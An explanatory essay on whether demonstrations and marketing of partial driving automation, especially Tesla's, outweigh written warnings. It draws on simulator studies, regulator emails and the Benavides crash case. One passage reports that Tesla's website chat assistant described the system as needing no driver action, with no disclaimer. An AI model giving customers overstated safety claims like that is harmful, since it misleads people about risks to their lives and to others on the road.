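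A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness cite as a precedent, gave a clearer result. Forty people drove a simulated Level 3 car on a highway for 17 minutes. Before driving, some read an introduction that promoted trust in the system and others read one that lowered it. Drivers who read the trust-promoting introduction looked less at the road and instruments and spent more time looking at an unrelated task. When an obstacle required them to take over, they did so 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

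These drivers had a reason to respond quickly, and nobody sat next to them telling them to take the wheel. But a crash in a simulator hurts no one. A Level 3 driver is also allowed to look away until the car signals them to take over, so some of what these drivers did would be misuse only in a Level 2 car. The experiment varied what people were told and involved no demonstrator, so it supports the idea that an introduction can change how closely drivers supervise a car, but it doesn't show that watching someone else does.

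### How constant were the warnings?

Singer and Jenness state that neither version left out important safety information or contained anything false. But in the extracts they print side by side, the DriveAssist warnings are stronger. The DriveAssist text calls it "extremely important" to pay attention and tells drivers not to use a handheld device even when the system is on, while the matching AutonoDrive passage calls it "important" and does not mention devices. Two other passages could describe the same system, but only the DriveAssist one is a warning. It reminds drivers that the system "does not work reliably in all conditions", while the AutonoDrive text describes a powerful self-driving feature that works reliably under most limited-access highway conditions.

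Only one of the two extracts forbids using a handheld phone, which is an obvious explanation for the 32-percentage-point gap in willingness to use one. The ban explains less about the gaps for eating (38 points) and hands-free calls (26 points), which neither extract mentions. DriveAssist drivers may have taken a ban on one distraction as a hint about the others.

The name, the text, the narrator's tone, the demonstrator's posture and his personal endorsement all changed together in the experiment. A sceptic could read it as evidence that the *wording* of warnings matters, which is close to the opposite of the claim that demonstrations outweigh them. Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. For the same reason, they cannot say which difference between the booklet, the video and the in-person demonstration affected how people drove. The experiment does show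 that two introductions can contain the same basic facts, leave nearly everyone knowing the right rule, and still produce different beliefs and behaviour.

The study also had no neutral group, so the AutonoDrive material may have made drivers bolder, the DriveAssist material may have made them more careful, or both. Companies could use cautious demonstrations as a safety measure if these make people more careful, but if they only avoid the harm that exuberant ones do, cancelling the demonstration would work just as well.

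Singer and Jenness list several other limitations. Their recruitment advertisement described a car that could control its speed and stay in its lane without the driver using the controls, and many volunteers arrived expecting more self-driving than the car offered. The training seems to have corrected these expectations, but the advertisement could still have affected who signed up. The questions about the system's abilities were new, and nobody had checked how reliably they measured a driver's mental model. All the drives took place on a quiet road in dry weather and daylight. Having a researcher in the car may also have changed how people drove, so the study doesn't show how long an inattentive driver would take to notice a handoff when alone.

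### Do the differences last?

The two halves grew more alike during the drive, mainly because the DriveAssist drivers began taking their hands off the wheel more. If the four stretches count equally, the published averages imply that these drivers had their hands off the wheel 61% of the time in the first stretch and about 82% in the other three. AutonoDrive drivers went from 81% to about 90%, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to about 8 in roughly half an hour. The format of the demonstration had a more lasting effect on what drivers did with their feet. The gap between the in-person and video groups was 35 points in the first stretch and, by the same calculation, about 28 points afterwards.

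Beliefs changed in a similar way. After the drive, the two groups' confidence differed significantly in only three of the eight collision situations. DriveAssist drivers had become more confident in five of the eight, while AutonoDrive drivers had not become significantly less confident in any. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought that the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%, and among AutonoDrive drivers it rose from 56% to 67%. Nothing on the route had tested these beliefs, so an uneventful half-hour seems to have made people more optimistic about situations they had not encountered.

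Some misunderstandings hardly changed. After the drive, 84% of DriveAssist drivers knew that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides, but only 44% of AutonoDrive drivers did. (These figures follow the study's text. A table of answers by group appears to give them for vehicles behind the car instead.) In a later journal article on the questionnaire answers, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System in Relation to Branding and Training*, Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) conclude that most but not all of the differences persisted. They also report that before the drive, expectations about avoiding collisions varied with the training format, but afterwards they did not. The 2020 analysis had found nearly the reverse, a difference between formats only after the drive, so any effect of format on beliefs is probably weak.

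Beggiato and Krems (2013) had found that experience corrects drivers' misconceptions about a system. They studied adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead but does not steer. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes how 51 people drove the same 56-kilometre simulated highway three times over six weeks. One group received an accurate description of the system, a second received an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third read about extra problems that never occurred. With experience, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the accurately informed group. Trust grew steadily in the accurately informed group and in the group that had read about extra problems. It kept falling in the group with the idealised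 description, which Singer and Jenness note had the lowest trust after the final drive.

The two studies are consistent if drivers correct a mistaken belief only when something goes wrong. Drivers in the simulator experienced the failures that the idealised description had left out, while drivers on the Maryland highway experienced few failures of any kind. Most owners' early drives are probably more like the highway drives, and early use of any AI system that rarely fails would be similar. Until a failure happens, good experiences can add to the effect of an enthusiastic demonstration.

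Overselling may not always make customers lose trust in a company. In Beggiato's simulator, failures did not reduce trust when people knew about them beforehand. A company that mentions every limit in the manual but shows only the system's best moments might therefore keep its customers' trust even after some failures. Neither study tested this, but if it is true, companies have one weaker commercial reason to avoid overselling.

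The simulator study also contains good evidence that written warnings can make people more attentive at the right moments without a demonstration. Participants worked on a visual side task as they drove, and how often they completed it served as a measure of attention. Those who had read the accurate description did less of the task as they approached situations that the system might not handle, while those who had not read about the limits cut back only after they had encountered one.

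However, participants tended to forget problems that they had read about but not encountered, and their attention to those situations had already declined by the second drive. In another study, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust and learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and they again tended to forget limits that they had not experienced. The thesis recommends that cars remind drivers of these limits periodically. Singer and Jenness's participants had only about half an hour with the system, so nobody knows whether the remaining gaps between them would have closed by the fifth drive.

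The answer may also depend on what researchers measure. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) led 42 people to trust an automated car either too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos in which they might need to take over. The system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. The trust that participants reported quickly adjusted to match the system's accuracy, but their behaviour continued to reflect what the researchers had led them to expect. Although the participants were watching videos rather than driving, the result suggests that if a company surveyed its customers a month after a launch and found that their reported trust matched the product's accuracy, it could not conclude that the launch no longer affected their behaviour.

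### How much could the name explain?

The names DriveAssist and AutonoDrive might by themselves account for part of the difference. After the drive, 42% of AutonoDrive drivers thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of DriveAssist drivers. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. However, they do not report whether the drivers who found the name misleading also overestimated the system.

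Surveys have tested system names without a demonstration. Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation in Vehicles*, asked drivers to rate 13 terms on a seven-point scale from full human responsibility to full vehicle responsibility. Their ratings of several terms did not match the technical definitions. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey in which 2,005 American drivers each answered questions about two of five real Level 2 systems, chosen at random. The drivers heard the systems' names but not their makers or what they did. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names.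 Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, versus 3% for the other names.

So a name can change what people consider safe, at least when they know nothing else about the product. But Autopilot was already famous by 2018, and some respondents had probably seen Tesla's videos or news coverage, which would have influenced their answers along with the name. Singer and Jenness avoided this problem by inventing both names. Most respondents in the surveys also had little experience with such systems, and none were driving when they gave their opinions.

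The same difficulty arises with owners. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of people who regularly use partial automation. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were the least likely. IIHS thinks design and marketing both probably contributed, and points to Super Cruise commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. Those drivers behave much like the relaxed demonstrator in the experiment. But Super Cruise does permit hands-free driving, so its users could have learned that from the car rather than from the commercials, and people who want to drive hands-free may be more likely to buy it.

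A simple experiment that varied only the commercial would help settle the matter, but recent research has mostly turned to other questions. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) returned to driver training for the AAA Foundation in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, but they measured whether drivers would engage with the training and left its effectiveness for later work. To test the commercial's effect, researchers could film the same drive twice, keeping the name, script and narrator the same but changing where the driver's hands and eyes are, and then record where viewers look when they drive the car themselves.

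## What has Tesla shown drivers, and what did its manuals say?

Tesla has published both kinds of footage that such an experiment would need. In one of its instructional videos, the driver's hands stay close to the steering wheel, while in a promotional video that Tesla kept on its website for years, the driver's hands rest on his knees. Nobody assigned customers to watch one or the other, so we can't tell from Tesla's history how either video changed their driving. But that history covers ten years, long enough to compare what the company showed drivers with what it required of them, which also changed.

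### The man in the driver's seat

In 2016 Tesla released a video that opened with the written message "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." It also said that he was not doing anything and that the car was driving itself. The video then showed the car driving along local roads.

In the Benavides case, the parties did not materially dispute that Tesla staged segments of the video and that one of its cars crashed while the video was being made, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Autopilot engineer, testified in another crash lawsuit in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken over during test runs. He also said that Tesla meant to show what it could build, rather than what customers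 could already use. Viewers saw a successful run that Tesla had selected and had no way of knowing about the attempts behind it.

In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads. It told drivers to hold the wheel and never to depend on Autosteer to choose a path. Drivers had to enable the feature while parked, and each time they engaged it, they got a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. An owner who imitated the man in the video would have broken two of these rules by using the system on local roads and letting go of the wheel.

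The two messages are easier to reconcile if the video previewed a future product and the manual described the current one. Tesla wrote on the video's web page that unsupervised use depended on "achieving reliability" and on regulatory approval. In a California class action, Tesla argued that its manuals had made the need for a driver clear. The judge answered that the manuals described the cars' current abilities, while the plaintiffs were complaining about a promised one (summarised in Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). A careful reader could have distinguished the preview from the current product, but the video's opening message was in the present tense, and according to the ruling, the video was still on Tesla's site in August 2025, nearly nine years after its release.

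Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising. According to the same ruling, it reaches customers through its website, its social media accounts, sales events, newsletters and the personal account of its chief executive, Elon Musk. His conduct is therefore a large part of Tesla's advertising, although single statements can reach fewer people than one might expect given his fame. Two of his posts promising a self-driving trip across the United States drew only about 300 and 2,000 engagements. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software had read Tesla's description of it, but did not infer the same about Musk's posts.

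In a 2017 TED talk, Musk said that in about two years Tesla owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. This was a forecast, so a listener could believe it and still stay awake in their current car. On the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2018, he gave a demonstration, taking his hands off the wheel with a journalist in the car. Tesla was then telling drivers, in an on-screen message, to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk would have been in the crash if the system had failed, and in Henrich's theory this kind of personal stake makes an example persuasive.

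### The regulator's seven examples

On April 1, 2024, Tesla began a free trial of Full Self-Driving, or FSD, the more capable system it sells on top of Autopilot. It had recently replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised". NHTSA asked for a briefing, and on April 15 Tesla's representatives emphasised that the company told drivers in the manual, on the car's screen and in a YouTube video to remain vigilant and in full control.

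A month later Gregory Magno, a division chief in NHTSA's defects office, sent Tesla an email, which the agency later attached to its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Magno noted that the driver in Tesla's instructional YouTube video had their hands "very closely positioned on the steering wheel", in a way that indicated they were ready to intervene. He objected instead to seven posts on the company's X account, most of them reposts of customers' clips and stories, because he believed they conflicted with the message that the driver stays in control.

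| Tesla's post (2024) | What the customer showed or described | What Tesla added | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | The car crosses a parking lot among pedestrians while the driver's hands are off the wheel | A line about avoiding obstacles | 87,300 |
| April 4 | The car makes a U-turn at a dead end; the driver, hands off the wheel, calls it a robotaxi, then takes the word back | A description of the manoeuvre | 76,600 |
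| April 11 | A man having a heart attack lets the car drive him 13 miles to an emergency room | The system "helped owner get to the hospital" | 1.6 million |
| April 18 | An owner suggests that the system could keep ageing drivers on the road | The goal is "to eventually enable anyone to go anywhere" | 830,000 |
| April 26 | A driver wonders why the car is waiting at a green light, then sees someone speed past | The cameras are "never getting distracted or tired" | 16 million |
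| May 6 | The car drives for 50 minutes after leaving a garage at a sporting event | "$99 / month" | 4.8 million |
| May 7 | A driver keeps both hands away from the wheel except to answer the car's warnings | Supervised use can reduce fatigue | 50.3 million |

Viewers probably learn the most from the clip that Tesla reposted on May 7. When the car displays its hands-on-wheel warning, the driver turns a small thumbwheel and otherwise leaves the steering wheel alone. Many owners may not know that this is enough to clear the warning, and Bandura's evidence suggests that people mostly learn this kind of act by watching.

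Magno's case is weaker for some of the other posts. He wrote that comments under the May 6 video suggested advantages to using the system while drunk, but other people had written those comments under the customer's original post, and Tesla added only a price. A heart attack is an emergency, so a viewer could admire the man's escape without planning to ignore the road on an ordinary drive.

The seven posts had about 73.7 million views in total, nearly 350 times the instructional video's 212,500. Two of the posts account for 90% of those views. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because X can count a view when someone scrolls past a post, and many of the people who saw the posts did not own a Tesla. Every owner who used the system also saw the warnings in the car. Still, the video that showed careful use drew a tiny share of the views on Tesla's videos.

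Tesla's written messages also conflicted with one another. Magno reported that Tesla's online store described a car able to "drive itself almost anywhere", next to a disclaimer that the driver must supervise. The website's chat assistant described, without a disclaimer, a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If a customer who had used the website later stopped watching the road, this text could be as much to blame as any video.

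Magno acknowledged that Tesla could communicate with the public as it saw fit, but asked it to "revisit its communications". The email became public on November 8, 2024, during an NHTSA investigation. The investigation covered 2.4 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*. NHTSA had opened it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the accompanying letter, the agency asked how Tesla's warnings addressed the confidence its messages conveyed, and cited two more posts.

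Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment for *NHTSA Warned Tesla Months Before Self-Driving Probe*. It answered a follow-up question in the same investigation in 2025, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire reply. Tesla's best-documented answer to the complaint therefore comes from the April briefing, before the email, where it said that the manual, the screen and the instructional video already explain the driver's duty.

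### From hands to eyes

Tesla no longer tells all drivers using Full Self-Driving to keep their hands on the wheel. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page from a US manual for the Model S, Tesla called the system "a hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. In the matching warning of a later US edition, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla instead tells drivers to "remain attentive". It uses the same wording in its manual for the Netherlands. Tesla's Mexican manual for Model S cars built between 2012 and 2020 still requires hands on the wheel, probably because those cars have no camera facing the driver.

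All these manuals require the driver to pay full attention to the road, but the way the car checks this has changed. In July 2021 Tesla told people testing the software that the cabin camera could now detect inattention and sound an alert, as Tom's Guide's *Tesla warning* reported. Until then, the car had checked for attention by the weight of a hand on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply while looking at a phone. Supervising the car depends more on watching the road than on holding the wheel, so Tesla did not simply relax its requirements when it dropped the rule about hands.

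Still, Tesla had shown customers driving hands-free before its manual allowed it. An owner who saw those clips in 2024 and later noticed that Tesla had dropped the hands-on rule might conclude that its warnings always lag behind its software, and that the rule about watching the road will be dropped too. No study has tested whether owners reason like this. If they do, a demonstration could lead them to take a warning less seriously long after they have forgotten the footage.

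General Motors and Ford have avoided that conflict. Edmunds, a car-buying guide, once described GM's Super Cruise as the only system on sale that explicitly allowed hands-free driving, so the commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap show something GM permits. Ford's BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera monitors them, so its advertisements can show hands-free driving without contradicting the manual.

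An advertisement can follow every rule and still encourage people to supervise less, as the relaxed demonstrator in Singer and Jenness's experiment may have done. Viewers don't learn where to look from watching a driver clap along to a song. GM's commercials and Tesla's reposts could therefore have similar effects on attention, even though only Tesla showed conduct that its own manual prohibited.

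### Texting, and the oldest drivers

In August 2025, days after the jury in the Benavides case found Tesla partly liable, Musk posted "Teslas can drive themselves!", according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). At the shareholder meeting that November, he said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text at the wheel, which he called "really what people want to do". He also said the car was "a little strict" about drivers keeping their eyes on the road. On December 4, an X user asked whether the latest version allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

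In *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, Rogelberg (2025) compared these remarks with the Model Y manual, where Tesla told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. If the cabin camera detects such a device, the screen displays a reminder to pay attention. Rogelberg also noted that texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk has conceded it is "illegal in most states".

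Unlike a clip of someone texting, which shows what a driver does, these remarks are about what drivers are allowed to do. An owner who read both the manual and Musk's reply had conflicting instructions from the same company, one of them from the person in charge. If that owner then started texting, it would be a mistake to conclude that a demonstration had outweighed a warning, because the owner may have believed the more recent and more senior source.

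Tesla's own posts in 2026 often featured older people. According to Osmonbekov, in March the company reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying a Cybertruck and commented that the software "can give you back your freedom". That month its North American account also endorsed a video in which a 71-year-old Cybertruck buyer says, "My eyes are getting bad." *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* (Landymore, 2026) describes this post and Tesla videos of owners drinking espresso while the car drives. Electrek (2026) asked what would happen if, after a couple of thousand miles, the car needed a critical intervention that its driver could not make.

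Tesla also published a short web page about Lois, the 93-year-old San Diego resident in its July video, titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026). The main text describes a woman who can now "drive herself" to appointments and visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote states that the driver must remain attentive and ready to take over, and that the vehicle is not autonomous. The story is consistent with Lois paying attention, and some people of 93 may supervise a car perfectly well. According to Osmonbekov, the video includes a montage of her with her grandchildren and at the beach. Viewers learn where the car can take her but little about what she has to do on the way, which only the page's footnote explains. The page also invites readers to book a demo drive, and in Singer and Jenness's experiment, in-person demonstrations relaxed drivers more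 than videos did.

In September Musk reposted a clip of Larry, a 98-year-old driver from Farmington, New Mexico, who had told the makers of an independent car show that he did not want to check whether intersections were clear. "Look, I didn't have to look, you know!" he said as the car crossed one. Musk added a heart emoji, and the clip passed 9 million views, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*. Tesla's disclaimer still required active supervision.

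Larry had stopped looking before Musk shared the clip, so the post can't have caused his habit. He explained that the car had not made mistakes: "I take a chance that it won't, but the odds are good." He knew he was taking a risk and had estimated it from his own uneventful trips, much as the Maryland drivers grew more confident after an uneventful half-hour. The post matters because the people who watched it saw a cheerful man ignore intersections without coming to harm, and saw Tesla's chief executive respond affectionately without correcting him.

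Viewers may also miss errors that the camera has recorded. Tesla celebrated the approval of its software in Denmark in June 2026 with a promotional video. An analysis found several breaches of traffic law in the video, Wietlisbach reported in *Tesla wollte autonomen Fahrassistenten feiern*. Tesla presumably considered the drive good enough to publish. Viewers who do not know the local rules would have counted it as another success, so even unedited footage of every trip would not reveal all the failures to them.

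Customers have also heard for years that they will soon no longer need to watch the road. In 2017 Musk said he expected drivers to be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2024 he said that Tesla planned to have its Models Y and 3 running without human drivers the following year, according to *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024). In October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Someone who believes such a promise may see the rule to watch the road as a formality that will soon end, even though the software in their car still needs supervision.

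### How strong is Tesla's defence?

Tesla's warnings have an advantage over its videos because they appear in the car, as the driver decides how closely to watch. In laboratory research on warnings, examples were most persuasive when they appeared similarly close to the decision. By that standard, a post from months ago should have little influence. Tesla also enforces attention by monitoring the driver with a cabin camera. The car gives escalating warnings to anyone who looks away, so a driver who tries to copy Larry should be warned.

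How well this works is less certain. In December 2023, Tesla recalled cars over the Autopilot controls that are supposed to keep drivers engaged. By early May 2024, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was effective. Larry's account also suggests that a driver can fail to check many intersections without losing the use of the system. A camera can detect that a driver is facing forward more easily than it can detect that they are looking for cross traffic.

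Tesla also claims that FSD is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed for NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), said that nobody can verify this independently because Tesla releases so little data. Even if the figure is right, it describes cars whose drivers are supposed to be supervising, and some of the safety may come from their interventions. Owners therefore can't use it to judge how safe the car would be if they stopped paying attention.

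The argument is stronger for people who drive badly without help. NPR also interviewed Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in Colorado who had several minor collisions and then a serious crash before she got her Tesla. Even if she supervises imperfectly, she may well be safer with a good system than driving alone. Tesla could reasonably advertise that benefit, and showing an older driver who checks the intersection before the car crosses would not diminish it.

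Supervision may also become less valuable as the software improves. Tesla claims that version 15, which began reaching early users in November 2026, reduces critical interventions, when a driver must step in to prevent something dangerous, by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not disclose the baseline. If drivers previously had to intervene once every 400 miles, they would now do so once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for many Americans. If the old rate was once every 4,000 miles, the new one would be once every 100,000, and a driver might go most of a decade without having to intervene. Owners would need to know which rate is closer to the truth to decide how closely to watch, but neither the videos nor the manuals provide that information.

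## Did drivers act on what they had been shown?

Millions of people have seen Tesla's posts, but view counts don't show whether any of them drove differently afterwards. Finding out requires evidence of what a driver had watched, what they believed and what they then did. Lawyers tried to establish this in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed the evidence in a 98-page order that decided which claims a jury would hear.

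### What George McGee expected of his car

George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. On the night of the crash, he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home. Autopilot drives no faster than 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at an intersection, where the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. He would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour.

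McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car would not stop at stop signs or traffic lights. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes", and he expected it to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he said in testimony quoted by Fortune (2025). Bloom saw no contradiction, writing that a reasonable juror might conclude that McGee saw himself as the captain of a ship, who answers for the voyage but expects the first mate to be able to handle the vessel. Nearly all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment also knew their role, but many still overestimated what the car would do.

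The source of McGee's expectations is much less clear. There was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's 2016 video or heard Musk's statements, and he did not believe Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He said that his beliefs came from information about the vehicle, and that he had likely watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one that showed drivers operating the car without their hands. The order contains no other link between McGee and a demonstration.

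Musk said in 2016 that the car's radar would detect any dense object in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car would probably be able to stop. McGee believed something similar, but he could have come to believe it without hearing Musk's claim, since his car had a feature called Automatic Emergency Braking and he had never opened the manual that explained its limits.

McGee's driving record fits the hands-free video better. When a driver ignored too many reminders to hold the wheel, Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 of these lockouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over briefly and then continued with Autopilot on. On the night of the crash he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from another. He may have been copying the drivers in the video. He may also have learned from the first few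 lockouts that ignoring the reminders led only to a short stop.

McGee's behavior in the last seconds does not look like imitation. Tesla (2025) pointed out in a post-trial motion that the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the final 20 seconds. He drove that road every week, and he agreed that on every earlier trip the car had stopped at the sign only because he braked. So even if he trusted the car to avoid parked vehicles, that doesn't explain why he looked away as he approached an intersection where he knew he had to brake himself. He may have lost track of where he was, since he told the emergency operator that he had missed the turn.

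The plaintiffs' own experts could not supply the missing evidence. Mary Cummings argued that McGee had become complacent and felt the car would take care of things if he dropped his phone. McGee had not testified to that, and Cummings conceded it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot. Alan Moore, the other expert, acknowledged that people also run that stop sign in cars without Autopilot.

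### The claim that never reached the jury

The plaintiffs had accused Tesla of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone then relies on. This claim came closest to testing whether Tesla's public messages had changed anyone's behaviour, but Bloom dismissed it before the trial. Under Florida law, plaintiffs must themselves have relied on the statement, and Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders to whom Tesla had made no representation. Their lawyers argued that McGee's reliance should be enough, but Bloom disagreed. The jury therefore never had to decide whether McGee had relied on anything Tesla said or showed.

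Two claims survived, one that Autopilot's design was defective and the other that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla's main argument against the second was that nobody needs a warning about the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether a reasonable person would find it obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision is dangerous. She considered that open to dispute, partly because Tesla had made so many claims about how safe the system was.

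In this part of the case, Tesla's public messages mattered only for their likely effect on an ordinary consumer. Bloom wrote that whether McGee himself knew about them was "irrelevant" to this test. For a similar reason, she later let the jury hear some of Musk's statements about Autopilot, which could help jurors judge what an ordinary consumer would have expected the car to do. A researcher studying whether demonstrations change behaviour does need to know whether the driver was aware of such messages.

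Bloom also examined the written warnings. The messages on the car's screen did not mention what could happen if McGee ignored them, so she considered them closer to instructions than to warnings. The owner's manual mentioned injury and death, and its wording appeared clear. In Florida, a user who never read a warning usually cannot blame its wording for an accident. Bloom left the matter to the jury anyway, because the manual was available only electronically and Cummings had testified that drivers would struggle to find the warnings in it.

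Tesla replied that McGee had never read the paper manuals for his other cars either. If so, printing the manual would probably not have helped. His case is weak evidence on whether a demonstration can outweigh a warning that a driver has read, though it does show how a driver can form expectations without reading one. But McGee had received many reminders in the car and carried on.

### The verdict and the appeal

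In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, Insurance Journal reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

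Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla maintains that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the collision in those conditions. It also argues that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements, since McGee had not heard them and many were about future cars. Bloom had already rejected the first argument in her 2025 order because an injury can have several legal causes and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

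The two sides also disagree about whether Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road. The manual ruled out such roads, but McGee could still switch Autosteer on. Tesla says that in 2019 only the Cadillac CT6 restricted driver assistance to approved roads. Singer and Jenness used that car in their experiment, so however relaxed their demonstrator was, his audience could not have used the system on a road like McGee's.

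Tesla's supporters focus on the damages and the effect on other manufacturers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It notes that both claims were for strict liability, which concerns a product's condition rather than its maker's intentions, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. It also argues that punishing a company that followed industry standards would discourage others from developing safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

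The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies oppose any legal duty to adopt features that are not yet standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. None of these arguments depends on whether McGee copied a video, so a ruling for either side would not settle that question.

### Why a verdict is weak evidence of cause

The jurors could have held Tesla responsible for letting Autopilot run on the wrong roads, monitoring drivers poorly, failing to brake or giving inadequate warnings. Tesla complains in its motion that nobody can tell which theory the verdict rests on. A juror could have accepted any of them while believing that McGee had never watched a Tesla video. The 33% is a share of blame, not the probability that Tesla's messages caused the crash.

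Lawsuits also involve only the drivers who crashed. Suppose 90% of Tesla owners have seen a video of hands-free driving. Even if such videos have no effect, about 90% of the owners who crash will have seen one. To detect an effect, a researcher would have to compare the owners who crashed with owners who had not seen the videos, or at least with owners who had seen them and kept watching the road, but a court has no reason to look for either group.

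McGee's testimony has limits as well. He described his beliefs after a crash that killed someone, so he had a motive to blame the car. He also admitted much that counted against him, so he was probably not just shifting responsibility. But people often don't know what has influenced them. Dear-Ferguson's participants, for example, did not notice that litter affected their intentions. McGee could have overestimated or underestimated how much Musk and the videos influenced him.

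In *Maldonado v. Tesla*, a California case over another 2019 crash, a judge left a jury to decide whether the driver had relied on Musk's statements. Such a ruling requires only enough evidence for reasonable jurors to disagree, which is a much lower standard than proof.

The family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez also sued Tesla in California. He died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a highway at the scene of an earlier accident. In May 2025 the judge allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, including over Musk's public statements, according to 凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The obstacle in *Benavides* did not arise because the person who might have relied on Tesla's claims was the driver. But Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case, and Mendoza Martinez was not alive to testify about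 what he had watched.

Tesla has also won jury trials. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected the claims of Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median while on Autopilot. Six months later a jury in Riverside County, California, found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 whose owner, Micah Lee, had died in a crash. These verdicts and the Florida verdict are all weak evidence about whether demonstrations are dangerous, because the juries were deciding whether particular cars were defective and whether Tesla was to blame for particular crashes.

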